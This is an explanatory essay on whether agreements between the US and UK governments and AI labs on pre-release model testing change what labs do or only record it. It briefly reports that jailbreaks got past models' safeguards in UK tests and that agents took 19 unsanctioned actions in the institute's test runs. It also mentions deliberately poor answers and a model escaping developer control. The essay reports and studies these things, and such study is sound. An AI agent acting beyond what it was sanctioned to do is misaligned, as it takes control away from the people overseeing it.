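# Do formal agreements between governments and AI labs change what the labs do, or record what they already did?

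## Who tests whose models, and under what kind of agreement

Since 2023 the American and British governments have made a series of agreements with AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under many of these agreements, a lab lets government staff test a new model, often before its public release. On 5 May 2026 the US Department of Commerce announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the announcement as *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In it, NIST also reported that its testing centre, CAISI, had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

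If the testing was already under way, it is unclear what the new agreements added. They may have given the government more models to test, or deeper access, than it would otherwise have had, or they may have recorded what the labs were already doing. The figure of 40 does not show which, because NIST did not break it down by company or separate tests before release from tests after it. The figure may also include tests of models from two other labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had had agreements with the centre since 2024. It is also unclear whether the promises that labs made in Washington in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the code of practice that the European Union published in 2025, changed what labs did or recorded it.

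### From access to release

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders test a model before its developer releases it to the public. The labs also test their own models, so the British institute has described its work as a "supplementary layer of oversight", according to the trade association techUK (2024). When the institute was founded, the UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that governments should do this testing because labs' own safety research follows no common standard of quality, and because tests that touch on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only a state has.

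The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, has said it concentrated on testing systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. One way to identify these in advance is by the computing power used in training, since capability tends to rise with it, but the institute acknowledged that this method could miss dangerous systems. According to NIST, developers often give testers versions with reduced or removed safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. If a model refuses to plan a cyberattack, the tester learns very little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. To test the safeguards themselves, testers need them in place and need to know how they work. For this work, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

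In April 2024 the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested publicly available models on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. The models supplied potentially harmful knowledge in some fields and struggled in others, and even basic "jailbreaks", prompts worded to make a model ignore its rules, got past their safeguards. The institute also planned to study how much a model adds to what a malicious person could do without it, and to test agents, which are models that plan and use tools such as a web browser with little supervision. The tasks include cybersecurity puzzles, hunting for flaws in software, and problems that need a long chain of reasoning, according to Eastern Eye, a British newspaper. In the United States, staff from other agencies can take part in testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the 2026 agreements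 allow tests in classified environments.

The tests themselves carry risks. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that across 122 runs in late July 2026, the British institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no real-world harm.

The findings go to the lab, and the public sees less of them. When the American centre signed its first agreements in August 2024, it planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Britain's AI Security Institute says it cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material, and it keeps the details of its methods confidential so that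 nobody can prepare a model for the test. It sometimes publishes quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it held back from the public for fear of what it could do to computer networks, and the institute released its findings within six days, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The lab then decides whether to repair the weakness, delay the model, or release it as it stands. NIST calls the hoped-for result "voluntary product improvements". As techUK pointed out, the British institute is not a regulator and does not certify systems as safe or unsafe. In a review of its first year, the AI Safety Institute called the companies "ultimately responsible" for the safety of their models. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), the order's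 testing scheme cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

So the testers have no veto, but that doesn't mean the government has none. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It lists this among the administration's "other approaches", separate from the voluntary scheme.

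### The American and British centres

The American centre has had three names. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), following President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the institute remained. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and gave the centre the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The third name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to replace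 "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reported. The two terms have the same legal meaning for now, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match Lutnick's list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

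No act of Congress secured the centre's existence when the 2026 agreements came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. An administration can therefore rearrange it at will. In October 2026 the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

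Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the British AI Safety Institute in 2023, the same year he hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government called it the first state-backed organisation devoted to advanced AI safety in the public interest, and gave it the mission of preventing sudden leaps in AI from catching Britain or the rest of the world unprepared. In a February 2024 progress report, the institute said it had added 23 researchers since the previous October and had begun pre-deployment testing. In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed an agreement to work together, and they later ran several joint tests. The government renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the initials AISI.

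### What a signature obliges a lab to do

The weakest form of agreement is a public pledge, in which a company promises, usually alongside a government, to do certain things and faces no penalty if it doesn't. One example is the White House commitments of 2023, which 16 companies had joined by August 2024, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* describes another, made before the Bletchley summit, in which Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic agreed to let the British institute see their models before release. Companies also pledged in Seoul to publish safety policies. In September 2026 six American companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*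 places it within a self-regulatory approach.

A lab that breaks a pledge damages its reputation if somebody notices. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that the two labs would not let the British institute test their new models, and added that this was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. Because the system is voluntary, the institute cannot compel the labs to allow testing.

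A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do together. The American centre's agreements of August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI were MoUs that set up a framework for access to major new models before and after release. Government agencies also sign MoUs with each other. NIST notes that CAISI has one with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, on evaluating AI at the point of purchase. An MoU is more definite than a pledge because it names a counterpart who will notice if the lab stops providing models. But it usually carries no legal penalty. If a lab stops cooperating, the government can protest, renegotiate or end the agreement. Outsiders might not find out, because the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service.

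American law also offers something closer to a contract, the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a federal laboratory can join a company, university or non-profit on a research project. Both sides can contribute staff, equipment and know-how, but the government cannot pay its partner. The parties agree in advance who will own any inventions, and the law protects the partner's trade secrets from disclosure, which matters to a lab handing over an unreleased model. CAISI has signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit. A partner can usually withdraw after giving notice, and the agency can end the project. Duties about confidentiality and ownership are more binding, and breaking them may lead to a legal claim. The statute does not empower an agency to demand a model from anyone. In its May 2026 notice, NIST called the new documents "agreements" without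 naming their legal form.

An executive framework starts from the other end, with a president's instructions to his own officials. In Executive Order 14409 Trump told several agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. It is to work as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test.
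2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order binds the agencies but lets labs stay out, so it commits a lab to less than a signed CRADA does. It sets no penalty for leaving. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. A later president can also revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline but would not disclose the contents. The framework was still not public on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A lab considering staying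 out may also weigh the government's other powers. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons.

A government can punish a lab for noncompliance only under a statute. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Labs can voluntarily follow the EU code of practice to show that they comply with parts of the act. Congress has been slower. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, one of the main federal proposals, was still reworking it at the start of December 2026. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, and a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety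 Bill* (2026), describes a narrow power to stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could use it, and only by asking a federal judge. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. In Britain, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, eWeek reported in August.

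### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Agreement or measure | Parties | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven companies at first, 16 by August 2024 | Public pledge |
| By November 2023 | Access to models before release for the British institute | Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic; UK government | Public pledge |
| April 2024 | Cooperation on testing | US AISI and UK AISI | MoU |
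| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | AI companies; UK and South Korean governments | Public pledge |
| 29 August 2024 | Research and testing agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI; US AISI | MoU |
| July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Model developers; European Commission | Voluntary code linked to a statute |
| 5 May 2026 | New testing agreements | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI; CAISI | Signed agreement |
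| 5 May 2026 (announced) | Renegotiated versions of the 2024 agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI; CAISI | Signed agreement |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | US agencies; labs that choose to join | Executive framework |
| August 2026 | Completion of the framework under that order | US agencies; labs that choose to join | Executive framework |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI; White House | Public pledge |

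## How to tell a changed practice from a recorded one

The press release for an agreement may read the same whether or not the lab does anything new. To find out whether the agreement made a difference, someone has to compare what the lab did after signing with what it did before, and with what it would have done anyway.

### Formalising and expanding

An agreement formalises a practice if it puts the practice in signed or published form without changing it, and expands the practice if it adds something to it. Outside testing of AI models can grow or shrink in five ways: which labs take part, which of their models they hand over, how early the testers get them, how deeply the testers can look inside them, and what happens when the testers find a problem. An agreement expands testing if it causes growth in any of these, and only formalises it if it causes no change in them. If a lab had already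 decided to hand over its models a month earlier than before, an agreement that promises the extra month only records that decision.

An agreement can expand testing at one lab and formalise existing testing at another. The agreements of May 2026 raised the number of labs that had signed with the American centre, CAISI, from two to five. But the number of labs whose models CAISI tested rose only if the three new labs had not already been sharing models informally.

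A participating lab may still hand over its flagship model but withhold minor updates or models that only its own staff use. In September 2026 Henry de Zoete, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), told a parliamentary committee that the institute could test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. That range does not cover every model. America's National Security Agency wants access to more models, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing programme.

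Early access matters mainly because it gives testers time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that the time outside testers get ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, testers can try basic prompts and run tools they already have, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. Longer access can delay a launch, and the lab may keep changing the model during testing, so that the released version differs from the one tested.

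Depth of access has more steps. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets them see or alter some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets them see and alter all of them. Most current third-party testing is black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The table follows the scheme of Charnock and colleagues and lists the steps in rough order.

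| What testers get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|
| The public interface | See what an ordinary user would see; refusals may hide what the model is able to do |
| A version with reduced safeguards | Estimate the upper limit of the model's dangerous capabilities |
| The model's internal reasoning, which it writes out before answering | Tell a refusal or a deliberately poor answer from real inability |
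| Partial access to the internals, including further training on the testers' own data | Bring out hidden behaviour and measure capabilities more precisely |
| Full access to the weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) and the signals passing through them | Find capabilities and behaviour that prompts miss entirely |

The first three rows all count as black-box access, so an agreement could deepen access considerably without changing the label. A lab can also give full access without handing over a copy of the weights, by letting testers work through an interface while the weights stay on its servers.

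Testers can also learn more about a model from its developer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI then attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could have checked this itself if it had seen the full internal reports.

Agreements also differ in what the lab must do when a tester finds a fault. Under the weakest kind, the tester sends a report and the lab may ignore it. A stronger agreement might require the lab to answer in writing, and a still stronger one might require it to repair the fault before release. Under the strongest kind, the lab would need the tester's permission to release the model. The American and British agreements are close to the weakest kind.

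An agreement may also strengthen a practice in one way and weaken it in another, for instance by covering more models but giving testers less time with each. Reporting both changes is better than combining them into a single measure, since nobody knows how to weigh extra models against lost testing time.

### When the text stays and the practice shrinks

Testing can also shrink while every agreement stays in place, as it did in Britain in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, although it gave comparable American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The FT called this the first time a major model had not reached the institute before launch.

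Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to a set of American organisations. It probably withheld the model because of the request, but it has not confirmed this.

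None of this required anyone to amend a document, so someone who read only the agreements would have noticed no change. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* is voluntary and not legally binding. Kelly reported that de Zoete still wrote, in the letter where he discussed the missing model, that the institute "maintains long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers".

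Britain regained access in October. The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). An analyst who measured British access in August and again at the end of October could have missed that it had been lost and restored in between.

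### Does it matter if an agreement only formalises?

There is a good argument that an agreement matters even if it changes nothing on any of the five dimensions on the day the lab signs it.

Informal access often depends on a few people who know each other, and it can end when one of them changes jobs. An agreement gives the lab a fixed contact. NIST, for example, describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the U.S. government for testing commercial AI systems.

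An agreement can also settle legal terms in advance. Before a lab hands over an unreleased model, its lawyers will want to agree on confidentiality, who may use the model, and what happens if something leaks. Charnock and colleagues expect that settled protocols would cut the time labs and testers spend negotiating. If testers have only a week, saving a few days on paperwork may determine whether they can test the model at all.

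Signing an agreement also makes it harder for a lab to drop a practice, because officials and journalists will ask why it stopped. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, British officials complained to the press, and de Zoete wrote to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee about it.

A practice may last longer once it is part of a formal agreement. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models for 36 months, whether or not the people who signed it stay in their posts. The American agreements of 2024 outlasted the administration that made them, though the next administration renegotiated them to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. A formal agreement may also prepare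 for a later expansion. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* mentions an "existing partnership" with AISI that the two sides may expand.

The best argument on the other side is that a non-binding agreement makes no difference, because a lab that wants to share its models will do so anyway, and the agreement can't make it continue if the lab or its government stops wanting to. This fits well with what happened in September 2026, when a request from Washington was reportedly enough to put the institute's access in doubt, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both had memoranda with Britain. TNW reported that Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing.

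On this view, formalising a practice may even do harm. Wang, Huang and colleagues warn in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action at a company that has changed nothing. Legislators who share the illusion may see less need for a law. The government contact that an agreement fixes can also change. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that staff at the American centre, by then called CAISSI, were reporting informally to a White House office. A lab that had agreed to work with a technical agency might then deal more directly with the president's staff.

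This argument seems right about strong pressure but too hasty about weak pressure. Usually a lab has no strong preference about sharing a model, and someone with a launch date to meet and too few engineers has to decide whether outside testing is worth the trouble. A standing agreement could tip that decision, even if it could not withstand a request from the White House. Checking this would require comparing labs with and without an agreement under the same pressure. The events of September don't allow that comparison, because both labs that the White House reportedly approached had signed agreements.

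### What would have happened anyway

A lab's baseline is what it was doing before an agreement. Its counterfactual is what it would have done afterwards without the agreement. The agreement's effect is the difference between what the lab did afterwards and the counterfactual.

The lab knows what it did before the agreement, and outsiders can sometimes reconstruct this from published reports. Nobody can observe what the lab would have done without the agreement. Its earlier practice can stand in for that only if nothing else would have changed the lab's behaviour in the meantime.

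Comparing labs that signed with labs that didn't can also mislead because of the selection effect, meaning a difference between the two groups that existed before anyone signed. A lab that already sends its models to outside testers gives up very little by promising to continue, so it will sign more readily. Wang and colleagues suspected something similar when early signers of the White House commitments scored higher than later ones. Researchers who study treaties and industry programmes face the same problem.

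An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose some labs sign an agreement on pre-deployment testing and others do not, and someone measures the share of each group's new models that outsiders test before release.

| Invented figures | Before the agreement | After the agreement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 60% | 90% | +30 points |
| Non-signers | 20% | 45% | +25 points |
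| Gap between them | 40 points | 45 points | +5 points |

Most of the 45-point gap after the agreement is a selection effect, because the signers were already 40 points ahead before the agreement existed. A minister who credited the agreement with the whole gap would be assuming that the signers would have been at 45 per cent, like everyone else, if they had not signed.

The minister could instead use the signers' own rise of 30 points. Comparing the signers with themselves removes the head start, but the minister would have to assume that they would have stayed at 60 per cent without the agreement. That is hard to believe, because the non-signers rose by 25 points over the same period.

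The last figure is the amount by which the signers' rise exceeded the non-signers' rise:

(90 − 60) − (45 − 20) = 5 points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the agreement the signers would have risen by the same 25 points as the non-signers, from 60 to 85 per cent. If so, the agreement accounts for the remaining five points. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. The method removes any fixed difference between the groups, but the assumption fails if, for example, the labs that signed were already planning to expand their testing faster than the others.

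It may also fail because no lab can test more than 100 per cent of its models. The signers had only 40 points left to gain, while the non-signers had 80 and gained 25 of them, or about 31 per cent. If the signers had also gained 31 per cent of their remaining points without the agreement, they would have reached 72.5 per cent. The agreement's effect would then be 17.5 points instead of five. The two estimates use the same data but define "the same change" differently, the first as an equal number of points and the second as an equal share of the points left to gain.

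Figures from earlier years would help. If the two groups had changed in similar ways for several years before the agreement, it would be more reasonable to think they would have continued to do so without it. This still wouldn't prove that they would have, since something else could have affected only one group when the agreement was signed.

### Why AI labs are a hard case

There are very few labs. If the signers in the invented example released 20 models between them, a difference of five percentage points would amount to one model, and one manager's decision could produce or erase the whole effect. The labs that didn't sign, which serve as the comparison, may also differ from the signers in size, business or country.

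Testing has been changing quickly for reasons unrelated to any one agreement. As models became more capable, labs had their own reasons to look for dangers. Charnock and colleagues noted in January 2026 that some recent outside testers had longer access and could read models' reasoning, and that labs often arranged outside assessments that no law required. A lab may also have signed several agreements within a couple of years, so if its testing then improves, each government involved can claim the credit.

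Labs that don't sign an agreement may still react to it. They may copy the signers because customers begin to expect outside testing, or because they hope to head off a law. If they do, comparing signers with non-signers understates the agreement's effect, because the agreement has changed both groups. In the invented example, suppose the agreement caused 10 points of the non-signers' 25-point increase. The general trend would then account for only 15 points, and the agreement would have raised the signers' testing by 15 points instead of five.

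Labs may also act before they sign. Suppose the signers were testing 50 per cent of their models when the talks began and 60 per cent by the day of the signing, because the government had asked for the increase during the talks. A baseline taken on the day of the signing would leave out those 10 points, although the agreement caused them. The agreement could also get too much credit if a lab delayed a planned improvement in order to announce it at the signing.

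The texts of some agreements are secret. In September 2026, organisations from the left and the right asked the Trump administration to release its testing framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what a lab promised. If they also don't know which labs take part, they can't compare signers with non-signers.

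Following a single decision closely will often be more useful than comparing averages. An investigator would ask what a tester found, when the lab learned of it, and what the lab changed before release. This requires good records from both sides, but not a large number of labs.

### What to ask about a new agreement

1. Which labs were already giving outsiders their models before the signing, and which models were these?
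2. Which of the five dimensions does the text change, and by how much?
3. Did any lab change its testing while the talks were still going on?
4. What did labs that stayed out do over the same period?
5. Can outsiders read the text and find out whether a lab has kept to it?
6. What happens to a lab that stops cooperating?
7. Has the practice come through a rushed launch, a new chief executive or a new government since the signing?

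The answers will rest on evidence of very different quality. From weakest to strongest, the main kinds are:

1. A press release, which establishes little more than that the parties wanted to announce something.
2. The text of the agreement, which lets a reader check what each side intends and whether anything binds them to it.
3. A statement by one of the parties that testing took place, such as CAISI's count of its evaluations. A total like this cannot show a change unless there is an earlier total to set beside it.
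4. A tester's published report that gives the dates, the version of the model and the kind of access. Several such reports in a row can reveal whether access became earlier or deeper.
5. A comparison of signers and non-signers over time, built from reports of that kind. It gives an estimate of what would have happened anyway, if its assumptions hold.
6. A documented change that a lab made because of a tester's finding, such as a repaired safeguard or a delayed launch, with dates that both sides confirm. This is strong evidence that the testing mattered. To credit the agreement as well, one has to show that without it the tester would not have had the model, or would not have had enough time or access to find the fault.

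## The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the Biden White House about how they would develop AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product.

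### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text of the first round. In short, each company promised to:

1. have its own staff and outsiders red-team its models, which means attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments, through a forum that it would set up or join;
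3. protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and from its own staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report faults, for example through bounties;
5. develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what its models can do, where they fail and how it tested them;
7. do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
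8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The fact sheet for the second round described the first promise as testing models "before their release", partly by independent experts. The promise itself is looser. It commits a company to a red-teaming regime that draws on independent experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope", but sets no deadline for their tests. It doesn't give the government access to any model, specify how deeply outsiders may examine one, or require the company to fix the problems they find. Of the five ways outside testing can grow, the text therefore addresses only two, the companies taking part and the models covered.

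The commitments also had no enforcement mechanism. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that they might be enforced indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices and has in the past treated a broken public promise as one. That might work against a company that promised a bounty programme and never opened one, but it would be much harder to use against one that promised, in the words of the seventh commitment, to "commit generally to" protecting children.

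### Which models counted

Five of the eight promises apply only to models or systems in scope, which in July 2023 meant models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models that a new one would have to surpass, so on the day of the signing these promises covered no model that anyone had released. A company could also have released new models as capable as GPT-4 without testing them and still have kept these promises. It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it meant the date of each release, a company that was always slightly behind the leader would never have had a model in scope.

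The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for the September round, closed this gap. It covered any model more powerful than its developer's previous best, so a company behind the leaders was covered as soon as it made a better model of its own. But the new text was weaker in other places. Companies had to look at the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they could share information only as far as privacy law and their contracts allowed. The September text doesn't mention whether the first seven companies took on the wider scope.

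### What the first seven were already doing

Some of the promises described existing practice. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had more than 50 outside experts attack the model, and it described their work in a system card, a document published with a model in which the lab reports its tests and their results. OpenAI had also opened a bug bounty programme before it signed. In a later account of how it was keeping the commitments, Google said they built on work it had begun in 2014. A company that sells a model also has to tell customers what the model can do, even if it has made no commitment to report this. Wang and colleagues, who later scored all the signers, found that every one reported its models' capabilities, and attributed this to market forces.

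The third promise, to protect model weights, also left room for companies to carry on as before. It covered only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so Meta could go on publishing its own. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, wrote that month that Meta was so eager to get its models to developers that it had made many of them open source, according to OODA Loop's *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?*.

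Other promises went beyond what most of the seven companies were doing. The watermarking clause applied only to products introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", so its drafters evidently expected that companies would have to build one. The first promise listed dangers ranging from radiological weapons to models that copy themselves. Seventeen months later, Wang and colleagues could find only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had red-teamed for all of them. Only Anthropic had publicly indicated that it had a programme to detect insider threats.

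The forum in the second promise may be the best candidate for something the commitments helped bring about. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, the same month they signed. President Biden and Vice President Harris had called the chief executives of the same four companies to a meeting that May. The White House may have prompted them to set up the forum, or they may have been planning one anyway and were happy to promise it. Amazon and Meta also signed in July 2023 but did not join the forum until May 2024, so signing alone did not get them to join quickly.

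### What journalists found after a year

Roose had called it a step forward that such bitter rivals agreed to anything. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step but wanted binding regulation to follow (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

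On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers what they had done about each one. All but Inflection replied. She found that companies were doing more red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but she found less evidence that they were sharing information, rewarding outsiders for reporting faults or publishing reports. Her article concluded that it was "not clear what the commitments have changed", according to the Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* Merve Hickok, a University of Michigan lecturer whom Heikkilä interviewed, thought the companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI (Hindi 2024, *Hickok*).

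Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called adherence to the commitments "patchy" in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. The companies were more positive. Miller (2024) wrote in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* that in November 2024 they reported they were working to fulfil the commitments, while former employees and board members were warning lawmakers about the industry.

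In testimony to the Senate that September, Harris (2024) argued that competition undoes voluntary restraint. His example was Facebook, which in 2018 chose to show users fewer viral videos. TikTok showed them instead, and Facebook and Instagram have since tried to win back their audience with very similar videos. He called the White House commitments positive but insufficient. The Facebook case is a good reason to doubt that a promise requiring sacrifice will last when rivals haven't made it. It is less relevant to promises that require little sacrifice, or to a pledge that all the main rivals have signed, as most of them had here.

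Heikkilä relied on companies' own replies and had no fixed standard for judging whether a company had kept a promise. Wang and colleagues tried to provide one.

### Scoring the sixteen companies

Their study, published in 2025, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. The commitment on red-teaming, for example, became three: whether the company red-teams its own models, whether it has outsiders do so, and whether the work covers all the dangers listed in the commitment. Scoring 16 companies on every indicator produced 480 scores.

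To answer the questions, the researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical papers, policies and system cards. They excluded leaks and press reports. They collected the main documents by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to find more, and checked each link it returned. For questions about a particular model, they judged each company by its flagship model at the end of 2024. A company got one point for each indicator its documents showed it met, and zero otherwise.

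Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call the initial agreement substantial, which slightly overstates it. Companies met about half of the indicators, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between that level and perfect agreement. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

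The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%. The seven companies of July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight of September 2023 averaged 44.6%. (The individual scores printed in the paper average slightly less, 52.5% overall and 42.9% for the September group, so it is best not to read much into a difference of a point or two.)

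Scores also varied widely between commitments. The table uses averages from the preprint, an earlier version of the study in which the overall mean was 52.3%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 50% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Rewards for outside reports of faults | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarks and marks of origin | 4 | 92% |
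| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

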